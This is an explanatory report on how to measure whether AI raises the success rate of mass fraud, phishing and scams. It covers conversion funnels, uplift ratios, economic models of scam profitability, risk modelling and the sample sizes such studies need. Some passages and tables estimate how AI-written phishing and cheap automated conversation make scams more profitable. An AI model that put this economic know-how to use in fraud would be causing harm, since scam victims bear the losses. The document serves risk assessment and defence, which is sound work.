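# Measuring small changes in the success rate of mass fraud, phishing and scams

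## How mass fraud works and what "uplift" means

Mass fraud means trying the same deception on a very large number of people and expecting a few to hand over money. Phishing, its best-known form, uses messages that imitate a bank, an employer or a delivery firm to get the recipient to click a link, type in a password or pay a bill that doesn't exist. Other scams run through phone calls, dating profiles or advertisements for fake investments. Each attempt costs the fraudster next to nothing, so a campaign can be profitable even when almost everybody ignores it. *SPAM* (2011), a review of the technology and law of junk email, puts an experienced sender's costs at as little as $50 per million recipients, and gives 100 replies to 10 million messages, or one per 100,000, as enough for a profit.

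Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write such messages, translate them and converse with people who reply. If they raised the success rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, nearly every message would still fail, but there would be ten times as many victims. Such changes are hard to measure, partly because a campaign loses people between the first message and the payment.

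### From a sent message to a loss

In a hypothetical campaign, a group of fraudsters sends a million text messages claiming that a parcel is being held until the recipient pays a small customs fee.

| Stage | People left | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | 1,000,000 | |
| Delivered | 300,000 | 30% |
| Seen | 90,000 | 30% |
| Clicked | 1,800 | 2% |
| Card details given | 90 | 5% |
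| Money lost | 10 | 11% |

Marketers call this a conversion funnel. Each text message is one attempt, and the lure is the wording that all million recipients see. Filters and dead numbers remove most of the attempts at the start. Of the 90 people who type in their card details, most lose nothing because the bank refuses the charge or they notice in time. Ten people lose money, so the success rate per attempt is 1 in 100,000 if success means a loss, and about 1 in 556 if it means a click.

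The overall rate is the product of the shares in the right-hand column. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for common danger limits across AI companies, likewise calculates the success of a multi-stage attack by multiplying the probabilities of passing each stage, given that the attack passed the earlier ones. A tenfold rise in victims therefore doesn't require a dramatic change at any stage. If AI raised each of the five shares by 58% (delivery from 30% to 47%, clicks from 2% to 3.2%, and so on), the product would be about ten times larger.

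Doubling the clicks doubles the victims only if the extra clickers are as likely to pay as the original ones. They may well be warier people who would have ignored a clumsier lure but still give up at the payment page. In the extreme case, clicks rise from 1,800 to 3,600 and the number of victims stays at ten.

Long scams have fewer targets and more conversation, but they lose targets from stage to stage in much the same way. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), which covers fraud networks the company had banned from ChatGPT, describes a "ping" (the cold approach), a "zing" (stirring up enthusiasm or panic) and a "sting" (taking the money). A Cambodian network in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) followed this pattern with perhaps hundreds of targets, some of whom apparently lost thousands of dollars each. The last step should be counted separately, because a fraudster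 who holds stolen card details but can't turn them into money has not yet succeeded. When MITRE (2026), which maintains a widely used catalogue of hacking tactics, published a separate one for financial fraud, it added a stage for monetization, as SecurityWeek reported.

### Four factors and two kinds of uplift

A year's harm from a given type of fraud depends on more than the success rate:

yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × per-attempt success rate × loss per success

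*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses these four factors to model nine kinds of cyberattack. Its companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), covers the method. Anterola and colleagues combine the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker into a single count of attempts, which does not change the arithmetic.

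Murray and colleagues define two ratios from these factors. Efficacy uplift is the expected probability that an attack succeeds with AI, divided by the same probability without it. Volume uplift is the total number of attempts with AI (attackers times attempts per attacker), divided by the total without it. If the loss per success stays the same, harm is multiplied by both ratios, so three times the attempts at twice the success rate cause six times the harm.

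Efficacy and volume are harder to separate in practice than in theory, because AI can change who attempts fraud as well as how often they succeed. Suppose experienced fraudsters make a million attempts a year, and AI doubles their success rate from 1 to 2 in 100,000. Suppose it also draws in novices, who make nine million attempts a year and succeed in 0.5 of every 100,000. The experienced fraudsters now have 20 victims instead of 10, and the novices have 45, so there are 6.5 times as many victims as before. But the average success rate has fallen from 1 to 0.65 in 100,000. An analyst who compared the two averages would conclude that AI makes fraud less effective, even though it doubled the experienced fraudsters' success rate. An estimate of efficacy uplift therefore has to compare attackers with similar experience.

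The loss per success can mislead as well, because a few victims often account for much of the money. In *Give and Take*, Liu, Kappos and colleagues (2024) traced 671 payments to giveaway scams advertised on Twitter, in which fraudsters promise to double any cryptocurrency a victim sends them. Of those payments, 24 made up half the total value. If AI increased the number of victims tenfold but the new victims each lost very little, the total loss would rise by much less than tenfold.

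The evidence AI companies have published so far points more to volume than to efficacy. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that every scam operation it had banned that year used AI primarily as "a scaling and efficiency tool", typically for translation, writing messages and creating social media content. This is weak evidence about efficacy, because a company can see what fraudsters type into its model but generally can't see how many targets paid. OpenAI describes the full losses in the 2026 case as unknown. Translation also makes the two ratios hard to separate, because it adds volume by opening up new countries and may add efficacy by removing the clumsy phrasing that used to give a scam away.

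The word "uplift" has other meanings in the literature. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for experiments on how AI affects people's performance, lists several conflicting ones. The research organisation RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) ties it to bad actors and harmful real-world tasks, while OpenAI has applied it to changes between one model version and the next. The paper avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement. Efficacy uplift is a plain ratio, so it can also show a decline. A value of 0.8 means that attempts made with AI succeed less often than attempts made without it.

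### Absolute and relative change

A million attempts produce 10 victims at a success rate of 1 in 100,000, and 100 victims at 1 in 10,000. The success rate is ten times higher in relative terms, but in absolute terms it rises by only 0.009 percentage points, from 0.001% to 0.01%. The failure rate falls from 99.999% to 99.99%. Someone who hears only the absolute change could reasonably dismiss it and overlook the 90 additional victims per million attempts.

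A study might send ordinary lures to 100 people and AI-written lures to another 100. At these rates, the expected number of victims is 0.001 in the first group and 0.01 in the second. The chance that nobody in either group loses money is about 98.9%.

A study with 100 people per group couldn't detect the same absolute change in a more common outcome either. If 20% of people click, a rise of 0.009 points takes the rate to 20.009%. One person in a group of 100 counts for a full percentage point, which is 111 times as much, and chance alone routinely moves the measured click rate by about four points. Such a study can detect a large relative change in a frequent outcome, such as a doubling of clicks from 20% to 40%. The click then serves as a surrogate end point, an early and common outcome that researchers measure in place of the rare one that matters. Whether doubling clicks also doubles losses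 depends on the later stages of the funnel, which the study doesn't observe.

### When one success is the disaster

Much of the work on dangerous uses of AI is about single large incidents rather than the many smaller losses that fraud causes. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, is an example. The wording the California State Assembly analysed defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, "arising from a single incident". A single fraud rarely comes near either threshold. Anterola and colleagues cite FBI figures for 2024 of 859,532 complaints and $16.6 billion in reported losses from internet crime, or about $19,000 a complaint. The total, which they treat as a lower bound, is more than sixteen times the law's $1 billion threshold, but a definition based on single incidents can miss it altogether.

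For a severe attack, the usual question is whether someone can carry it out at all. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 novices had eight weeks to carry out laboratory tasks that model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the 77 who could use language models, 4 completed the core tasks (5.2%); of the 76 who had only the ordinary internet, 5 did (6.6%). Participants could retry as often as they liked, so the rate is per person and not per attempt, which makes sense when the worry is one capable person. Rare outcomes make measurement difficult here too. With only nine successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial can't rule out that language models doubled the success rate. Mass fraud already happens every day, so the question there is how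 often it works.

In some phishing attacks, a single success is enough. An intruder trying to get into one company's network, for example, may need only one employee to click. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) gives the chance of at least one click as 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that one message gets a click and N is the number of messages. Extra messages also raise the chance that somebody reports the campaign. In one version of the model, where automatic detection is 25% effective, the intruder does best by sending only two messages.

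Applied to mass fraud, this formula would hide the change that matters. If a million attempts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one victim is 99.995%. If the success rate rises to 1 in 10,000, that chance is practically 100%. It has barely changed, although the expected number of victims has risen from 10 to 100.

### End points and denominators

A success rate is meaningful only if it specifies what counts as success (the end point) and what the successes are divided by (the denominator). Phishing studies differ on both. *Phishing in an Academic Community* (2018) gives three click rates for the same experiment. Researchers sent 1,350 emails to students and got 741 clicks, which is 55% of the emails sent and 59% of the emails opened. Among the students who answered a survey, 70% had clicked.

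The measured success rate also depends on which outcome counts as success. In *A Study of Different Awareness Campaigns in a Company* (2023), 26% of employees clicked the link in a simulated phishing email and 17% went on to enter their data. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (2019) follows real attackers who write to a victim's colleagues from the victim's hijacked account. Success there means hijacking another account, and the median was one per 542 colleagues targeted. Liu and colleagues count paying victims, per tweet on Twitter and per view on YouTube, but caution against comparing the two rates directly because nobody knows how many people saw each tweet.

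Even when studies measure the same end point, the success rate depends on the lure and the apparent sender. *The History of Digital Spam* (2019) recounts an experiment in which 16% of targets gave up their login details to an unknown sender and 72% did so when the email seemed to come from a friend. The ratio of AI to human success rates therefore depends heavily on which human lures the researchers chose, and a bulk template is much easier to beat than a lure written by a skilled con artist.

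Researchers who measure only clicks have to assume how many of the people who click go on to pay before they can estimate how much money a campaign makes. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), a study of phishing emails tailored to each recipient, uses industry conversion rates for that step. These range from 0.6% for real estate to 7.9% for food and beverages, and the paper notes that illegitimate trades may convert differently. The same number of clicks could therefore produce about thirteen times as many paying victims at the highest rate as at the lowest.

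Results in biology also differed depending on what was measured. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on test questions from about 5% to over 17%, whereas Hong and colleagues found no significant gain in completed laboratory work. The studies also had different participants and tasks, so the choice of measure may not explain the whole gap, but the test scores could not have predicted the laboratory result.

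According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a claim should specify the population and task, the kind of AI access, the outcome, the comparison and the period. "AI makes phishing twice as effective" omits nearly all of these. It could mean that AI doubles the clicks per opened email compared with a stock template, among students in one week. It could also mean that AI doubles the losses per message sent compared with what professional criminals were already sending, which would be far more alarming.

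Hardly anyone sees the whole funnel. Murray and colleagues point out that attackers publish very little and that what they do reveal is typically about successes, but calculating a success rate also requires counting failures. Each kind of evidence covers only part of the funnel. Model tests and red-team studies, in which researchers play the attacker, mostly assess the lure or the model's help before any target has seen the lure. Small experiments and large field trials send lures to real people and count clicks and passwords. Measurements inside live criminal campaigns sometimes include payments. Loss statistics record the money lost but seldom the number of attempts.

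## Economic and risk models of mass fraud

People who commit fraud for profit need to take in more than they spend. A small change in the success rate therefore matters most when it makes an unprofitable type of fraud profitable, because people then start committing it. Security researchers have modelled where the break-even point lies. Their models also suggest that fraudsters change whom they target when the success rate changes, so the number of victims can change much more than the success rate does.

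### Attacks that scale and attacks that don't

In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research sorted attacks by how their costs grow with the number of targets. A scalable attack costs almost the same however many people it reaches. Threatpost's report on Herley's work, *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, gives the example of a phisher who already has the infrastructure, for whom sending ten million emails instead of five million adds a negligible cost. A non-scalable attack takes effort for each target, so doubling the number of targets roughly doubles the cost. Attackers who use non-scalable attacks reach far fewer people, so they have to find unusually valuable targets.

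Some frauds are scalable at the start and non-scalable later. In the "Nigerian scam", a stranger offers a share of a hidden fortune and then asks for fees to release it. Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* describes how this scam begins as a bulk email and turns into one-to-one manipulation once somebody replies. The paper counts ordinary phishing as scalable but spear phishing as non-scalable, because somebody has to look up each spear phishing recipient.

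The cost of researching and talking to each target protects many people. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives the example of people who use their dog's name as a password. Knowing the name may occasionally give an attacker access to a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth. This theory predates language models, but it is still useful here because they can do both the research and the talking.

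### The break-even point

Herley's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012) sets out the economics in a simple model. A population has N people, of whom M are viable targets, meaning that an attack on them would end in a profit. The density of viable targets is d = M/N. Attacking a viable target brings a net gain of G, and attacking anybody else loses the cost of the attack, C. A fraudster who attacks everyone makes

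profit = N × (d × G − (1 − d) × C)

which is positive only if

d > C / (G + C)

If 1% of people are viable, for example, the gain from a success has to be more than 99 times the cost of a failure.

If each victim hands over $2,000, a fraudster with a success rate of 1 in 100,000 breaks even when each attempt costs 2 cents. At 1 in 10,000, each attempt can cost 20 cents. The tenfold rise in the success rate lets the fraudster use methods that cost ten times as much, such as text messages instead of emails, or a few minutes of somebody's time. A tenfold fall in the cost of each attempt has the same effect on whether the fraud breaks even.

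When an attempt costs practically nothing, as with spam, almost any success rate is profitable and the fraudster has no reason to be selective. Ten times as many viable targets then means ten times as many victims. The relationship is less simple when attacking each target costs real money.

### Choosing whom to attack

A fraudster who can't attack everyone has to guess who is viable. Herley assumes that the fraudster scores each person on whatever is visible, such as address or occupation, and attacks everyone above a chosen cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more viable targets but also wastes effort on more non-viable people. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off, with one point for each cut-off. The vertical axis shows the true positive rate (the share of viable targets attacked), and the horizontal axis shows the false positive rate (the share of non-viable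 people attacked).

The area under the curve measures how good the score is. An area of 0.9 means that a randomly chosen viable target outscores a randomly chosen non-viable person 90% of the time. The fraudster earns most by lowering the cut-off until the next person is worth exactly as much as it costs to attack them, which happens where the slope of the curve equals

((1 − d) / d) × (C / G)

This slope gets steeper as viable targets become rarer. The curve is steep at the bottom left, where the fraudster attacks only the most promising people and leaves most viable targets alone.

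In one of Herley's examples, the area is 0.9 and a success gains nine times what a failure costs. The table applies this example to a million people, with each failure costing $1 and each success gaining $9.

| | 1 in 10 viable | 1 in 100 viable |
|---|---|---|
| Viable targets | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of viable targets attacked | 81.8% | 34.0% |
| Share of non-viable people attacked | 18.2% | 1.3% |
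| Victims | 81,800 | 3,400 |
| Total people attacked | 245,600 | 16,300 |
| Victims per person attacked | 33% | 21% |
| Profit | $572,400 | $17,700 |

Viable targets become ten times rarer, but the number of victims falls 24-fold and the profit 32-fold. Conversely, if a more persuasive AI made ten times as many people viable, the number of victims would rise 24-fold, because it would become profitable to target less promising people as well.

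The success rate per person attacked, however, differs by a factor of only 1.6 between the two columns, because the fraudster's choices offset most of the change. A researcher who compared the success rates of real attacks would therefore see a modest improvement and miss the 24-fold rise in victims. An experiment that sent the same lures to randomly chosen people would avoid this problem, but it wouldn't show how many more people the fraudsters then decided to attack.

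The model's best-known result is more extreme. When a success gains 100 times what a failure costs, a drop in viable targets from 1 in 100,000 people to 1 in a million cuts the number of victims by a factor of about a thousand. In a population of 200 million, that is a fall from about four victims to 0.003. (One passage in the paper gives 80 victims for the first case, but that figure fits a better score than the one the passage describes.) The thousandfold effect follows correctly from the formula, but it appears only where the fraud has already almost disappeared.

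The result also depends heavily on the quality of the score. If the area under the curve is 0.99 instead of 0.9, the same thinning out cuts the number of victims about 26-fold, from roughly 650 to 25. Herley doubts that fraudsters could build such a good score for a rare kind of victim, since they would need hundreds of past victims to learn from. A fraudster who needs one success in 20 attacks, when 1 in 10,000 people is viable, has to find features that are 500 times as common among viable targets as in the whole population. By comparison, in figures that Herley cites, mammograms flag women who have breast cancer only about 14.5 times as often as women who don't, even though doctors have decades of data.

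### Why a lure with more replies can earn less

Herley uses this to explain why Nigerian scammers say they are from Nigeria, the question in the paper's title. Mentioning Nigeria, which many people associate with this very scam, reduces the number of replies. This helps the scammer because each reply starts a long correspondence that usually ends without a payment. A far-fetched story in effect selects targets as the score does, by putting off nearly everyone who would see through the scam later and leaving the people most likely to pay.

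In a hypothetical example, a scammer sends each of two lures to a million people at negligible cost. Each conversation takes $20 worth of the scammer's time, and each victim pays $2,000.

| | Far-fetched lure | Plausible lure |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 500 | 5,000 |
| Victims | 20 | 40 |
| Money taken | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Cost of conversations | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Profit | $30,000 | −$20,000 |

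The plausible lure gets ten times as many replies as the far-fetched one and twice as many victims, but it loses money. A scammer needs one payment per 100 conversations to break even. The far-fetched lure yields four and the plausible one 0.8. A study that ranked the two by replies, or even by victims per email sent, would put the unprofitable lure first.

It is uncertain how far real scammers reason this way. Herley has no data on success rates and doesn't compare the earnings of different lures. The paper's densities are assumptions, including its suggestion that perhaps 1 in 10,000 people or fewer would fall for the Nigerian scam. The main evidence is a website that catalogues scam emails, of which 51% mention Nigeria and another 34% mention other West African countries. That pattern fits the theory, but it would also appear if scammers copied each other's templates. Telling the two explanations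 apart would require reply and payment rates for both kinds of lure.

### When conversation becomes cheap

Suppose AI now runs the same conversations for 20 cents each and persuades people just as well as the human scammer did. The break-even point drops from one payment per 100 conversations to one per 10,000. The far-fetched lure earns $39,900 and the plausible lure $79,000. The scammer switches to the plausible lure, and victims per million emails double from 20 to 40.

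The success rate has doubled per email sent but fallen from 4% to 0.8% per conversation. Neither figure reflects a change in persuasive skill, which is assumed to be constant. A laboratory test comparing the AI with human scammers in conversation would find no difference, and researchers could conclude from it that AI adds nothing. In terms of the two ratios defined earlier, the fall in cost alone has produced an efficacy uplift of 2 per email, with no increase in the number of emails.

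Cheap conversation also makes a scammer less likely to run out of money before finding a victim. Herley considers a scammer who pays $20 per attack and succeeds about once in 1,000 attacks. Even if each success brings in far more than the $20,000 it costs on average, a scammer who starts with $10,000 can afford only 500 attacks and has about a 61% chance of finding no victim. After 500 failures, the scammer can't tell whether the scam doesn't work or they were unlucky. At 20 cents per attack, the same $10,000 pays for 50,000 attacks, and the chance of finding no victim is practically zero. The scammer can therefore try scams with low success rates and learn which are profitable.

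AI assistance also weakens scam-baiting, in which volunteers answer scam emails to waste the sender's time. In Herley's model, enough fake replies could make a scam unprofitable. In the example above, 5,000 fake replies would cost a human scammer $100,000 but an AI-assisted one $1,000.

Other constraints limit how far this reasoning goes. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley argues that getting the money out is often harder than getting access to it. Banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves who steal bank passwords need "money mules", people who receive the stolen funds and send them on in a form that nobody can reverse. Each mule can handle only one or two transfers before they start to bounce. If a gang can find mules for only ten victims a month, an AI that delivers a hundred victims adds little. The model also leaves out competition, because it has a single attacker. When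 everyone can automate conversation cheaply, more scammers write to the same people, who may grow warier or have no money left. The success rate per attempt could then fall even as the total number of victims rises.

### Estimates of phishing profits

*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) examined the cost of writing phishing emails with AI by calculating how much an attacker has to earn per success for five methods of phishing 112 people. The fifth method, in which AI also researches each target, was still only planned for a future study. The paper expected automated research to reduce the time needed for tailored emails to nearly that of generic ones.

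*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* followed this up with measured click rates. The expected profit from one email is

profit = m × p × q − w × t − F

Here p is the chance that the recipient clicks, q the chance that a click leads to money, and m the amount gained. The attacker spends t hours on the email and gives up an hourly wage of w, and F is the fixed cost of sending the email and running the AI.

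The click rates came from the study's own experiment with 101 participants. The other inputs are assumptions: $136 per success from industry estimates, conversion rates from marketing, and an hourly wage of either $34.55 (the US average) or $5.47 (the Russian average). The table gives the resulting profit per hour at the Russian wage.

| | Generic email | Human expert | AI with human editing | AI alone |
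|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click rate | 11.5% | 54.2% | 56.0% | 53.8% |
| Time per email | 15 min | 30 min | 4 min 24 s | 1 min |
| Fixed cost per email | $0.01 | $0.01 | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| Profit per hour if 0.6% of clicks pay | −$5.10 | −$4.60 | $4.50 | $17.90 |
| Profit per hour if 2.35% pay | −$4.00 | −$2.00 | $36.50 | $94.80 |
| Profit per hour if 7.9% pay | −$0.60 | $6.10 | $137.90 | $338.60 |

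The AI and the human expert got almost the same share of people to click. The large difference in profit comes from the minutes in the second row. On these figures, a human expert at the Russian wage breaks even if about 1 email in 50 leads to a payment, and the AI breaks even at about 1 in 1,000. In effect, the study estimates what happens when spear phishing stops being expensive but is no more effective than a skilled human's.

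Some of its assumptions make the profits look too high. The calculation leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money, so the paper says its profits are probably overestimates. It also assumes that a criminal would get the same click rate as a study whose participants had signed up for it. If only 2% of recipients clicked and 2.35% of those clicks made money, an AI-written email would bring in 6.4 cents on average. That would cover the 5 cents of fixed cost but not the minute of labour, even at the Russian wage. Profit would then depend on whether a person really spends a minute on each email. Without that labour, the attacker would still make about a cent per email, and could send as many as the spam filters let through.

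The fixed costs may now be too high. The AI, including its research on the target, accounts for 4 of the 5 cents. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of generating an email at 0.2 to 0.4 cents.

The attacker also has to build the tool, which the 2024 study estimates would take 260 hours of an engineer's time, or $16,120. At the Russian wage, an AI phisher recovers this after 2,859 targets at the highest conversion rate, 10,213 at the middle one and 54,123 at the lowest. These are small numbers for mass fraud, and anyone who buys or copies a finished tool avoids most of the expense. The calculation supports the view that AI makes tailored phishing affordable at scale, but it doesn't show how much profits have risen, because nobody has measured q for criminals.

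### SaferAI's nine risk models

Profit calculations cover one attacker at a time. To estimate the harm to society, Murray and colleagues, led from the AI risk organisation SaferAI, estimated how AI changes all four factors of yearly harm in nine kinds of cyberattack. For each kind of attack, they described a typical attacker, target and method, and divided the attack into steps using MITRE's catalogue of hacking tactics. They then used incident reports, police and industry data, and expert review to set a baseline in which AI gives attackers no significant help.

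Two benchmarks measure AI capability. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench of 40 real software vulnerabilities that a model has to find, exploit or repair. The estimators read a description of the hardest task that an AI can solve, then give a best guess and a range for each factor if attackers had that AI. A computer repeatedly draws values from these ranges and multiplies them to produce a distribution of yearly losses. The estimates cover the best AI of autumn 2025, which solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, and a hypothetical AI that solves everything in both.

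Expected losses rose with the 2025 level of AI in seven of the nine scenarios. Phishing had the largest increase and one of the two largest volume uplifts. The estimators explained that AI already helps with writing personalised emails and gathering information about targets.

The phishing scenario differs from mass fraud, however. It describes an amateur with a budget of up to $1,000 and several days to spend, who researches a small firm or regional bank, gets into an inbox by phishing and changes the account details on a real invoice. The paper's historical examples are thefts of $470,000 and $2.8 million. Such a scheme involves few targets and large losses, so its place at the top of the list is weak evidence about scams that take small sums from thousands of people.

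Most of the estimates, including all those for phishing, came from a language model. Nine human experts worked on one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized firm. For the other scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented security experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

Human experts and the model used as a substitute for them both estimated the ransomware scenario, so comparing their answers helps show how reliable the substitute is. On probabilities, such as the chance that a step succeeds, the model's answers were within 6% of the humans' on average and always within 15%. On quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, its answers were up to 70% lower. The human experts also disagreed with one another much more about quantities than about probabilities. When the team combined all the factors,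 the humans' estimate of the increase in harm could be more than ten times the model's.

The number of attempts per attacker was not the largest driver of change in any of the paper's nine scenarios. The team calculated each factor's share from the logarithm of its multiplier. If AI doubled the number of attackers, raised attempts per attacker by half, tripled the success rate and left the loss per success unchanged, harm would rise ninefold, and the four factors would account for 32%, 18%, 50% and 0% of the change. The simulated experts kept attempts per attacker low, reasoning that more attempts raise the risk of being caught and that attackers lack the infrastructure to make them.

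Herley's model implies the opposite, at least for fraud that involves costly conversations, because pursuing more targets becomes profitable when each one costs less. The SaferAI result is weak evidence against this. It relies on a language model's estimates of a quantity. The language model differed most from the human experts on this kind of estimate, and its estimates tended to be lower than theirs. Most of the nine scenarios also involve break-ins at organisations, where infrastructure and police attention plausibly limit the number of attempts. A scammer with a chatbot may be less limited by either.

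The benchmarks are a further problem because, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge, neither tests social engineering, the manipulation of people. The language model therefore had to estimate how much better an AI would be at phishing from its ability to solve a certain hacking puzzle. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the modellers accept that relying on two benchmarks is probably the main limitation of their approach. They also report that some experts found the tasks irrelevant to the steps those experts were estimating.

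Some of the changes in the models may come from the method alone. In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, expected harm fell with the 2025 level of AI. The team attributes this partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the experts giving narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. Cutting off the long upper end of a range lowers its average even if nothing else changes. The team advises against using the paper's exact numbers for decisions. The paper's more lasting contribution is to show which quantities to measure, including the number of attempts per attacker.

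### What defenders can offset

The SaferAI models assume that attackers have full access to the AI and that defenders don't react. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, looks at the defenders' side. If a target has n independent defences and each fails with probability p, an attack gets through all of them with probability pⁿ. With ten defences that each fail 43% of the time, five attacks have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a breach. By the paper's formula, 25 such defences keep the risk at least that low against a million attacks, so two and a half times as many defences are enough to offset a 200,000-fold increase in attacks.

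Lohn models break-ins at well-defended organisations, where a single success is a disaster, so the overall formula doesn't suit mass fraud. The pⁿ part still applies. Suppose a scam message has to get past five obstacles, such as a spam filter, the recipient's suspicion and the bank's checks, and each stops 90% of what reaches it. The success rate is then 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If AI multiplies the number of messages by ten, adding a sixth obstacle that also stops 90% returns the number of victims to its previous level.

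This works only if the new obstacle stops 90% of the attempts that got past the others. Two filters that check for the same warning signs stop only slightly more attempts than one.

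## How many attempts a study needs

Researchers estimate an uplift ratio by comparing success rates with and without AI. Chance affects both rates, especially when successes are rare. Statisticians can calculate in advance how many attempts a study needs to be likely to distinguish a real difference from chance. For mass fraud, that number is often in the millions.

### What a result of zero rules out

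Suppose a researcher sends a lure to 300 people and nobody loses money. The true success rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of 1%, all 300 attempts would fail about 5% of the time, and at higher rates less often. The result therefore rules out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence.

For other sample sizes the limit is close to 3/n, known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations without a death or complication. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a complication may still have a true complication rate of up to 3%.

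Under the rule, a small study of fraud can exclude very little. Bulk fraud can already pay at a success rate of 1 in 100,000, and a limit of 1 in 100 is a thousand times higher. To show that a lure succeeds less often than 1 in 100,000, a researcher would need 300,000 attempts without a loss.

The upper limit is the highest success rate that fits the data, so it is a poor estimate of the true rate. If a lure fails in all 300 attempts, the limit is 1%, and multiplying that by a million messages would predict 10,000 victims from a study that found none. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that such limits, though meant to be conservative, can backfire in later calculations. They are also a poor way to compare two lures, because two lures that each fail 300 times have the same limit, even though the ratio between their true rates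 could be almost anything.

### Comparing two success rates

A comparison can go wrong in two ways. It can find a difference where none exists, and researchers usually accept a 5% risk of that (the significance level). It can also miss a real difference. Statistical power is the chance of detecting a difference of a given size, and 80% is a common target. The number of attempts needed in each arm, meaning each of the two groups, is approximately

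n per arm ≈ (z_α/2 + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ the rate with it. The expression in square brackets, divided by n, is the variance of the measured difference. Its square root is the standard error, the typical size of a difference due to chance. A measured difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors (z_α/2). If the true difference were that large, about half of studies would measure a smaller one and find no significant effect. For 80% of studies to find a significant effect (80% power), the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger (z_β), or 2.80 in total. Setting p₂ − p₁ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives the formula, whose first factor is about 7.85.

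*Statistical primer*, a guide to these calculations, uses a slightly different formula that pools the two rates. This formula raises the first figure in the table below from 550 to 553.

| Success rate without AI → with AI | Attempts per arm | Expected successes without AI | Expected successes with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% → 8% | 550 | 22 | 44 |
| 4% → 5% | 6,700 | 270 | 337 |
| 1 → 10 in 100,000 | 107,000 | 1.1 | 10.7 |
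| 1 → 2 in 100,000 | 2.4 million | 24 | 47 |
| 1 → 1.5 in 100,000 | 7.8 million | 78 | 118 |
| 1 → 1.2 in 100,000 | 43 million | 432 | 518 |

The first two rows show rates typical of clicks, and the rest show rates typical of actual losses. A study of about 1,100 people, 550 in each arm, can detect a doubling of clicks. Detecting a one-fifth increase in losses would take 86 million people across both arms.

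### Why successes matter more than attempts

When successes are rare, nearly every attempt fails in both arms, and the formula reduces to a simpler one. If R is the uplift ratio, the number of successes needed in both arms together is about

7.85 × ((R + 1) / (R − 1))²

The number of successes needed to detect a change does not depend on the success rate. Detecting a tenfold rise takes about 12 successes, a doubling 71, a rise by half 196 and a rise by a fifth 950. A study with 71 payments from 7,000 attempts measures the ratio about as precisely as one with 71 payments from 7 million, because the extra failures add almost no information. Researchers need large samples only because successes are so rare.

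This is why researchers prefer to measure early stages of the conversion funnel. In the parcel scam described earlier, detecting a doubling of the rate takes about 13,000 attempts per arm if the end point is a click and 2.4 million if it is a loss.

Studying who is most at risk requires an even larger sample. A researcher might ask whether AI raises the success rate more among older people than among younger ones. Each age group contains only half the sample, and the researcher must compare two estimated increases, both of them uncertain. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises planning for about four times the sample in such cases. For a doubling from 1 in 100,000, that is more than nine million attempts per arm.

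### Tests for small counts

The formula assumes that chance differences follow a bell curve, which is doubtful when the expected number of victims in one arm is only one. Exact tests avoid this assumption by calculating the probabilities directly. *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (2020) derives an exact test for Poisson processes, in which independent events occur at a steady average rate. Once the total number of events is known, the number that come from one process follows a binomial distribution, whatever the underlying rate.

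In a fraud study with equal arms, the test works like a series of coin tosses. If AI makes no difference, each victim is equally likely to come from either arm. Suppose 11 people lose money, 10 of them in the AI arm. A fair coin tossed 11 times gives a split at least that uneven, in either direction, only 1.2% of the time, so the result is significant. If the AI arm received two-thirds of the attempts, each victim would instead have a two-thirds chance of coming from that arm if AI made no difference.

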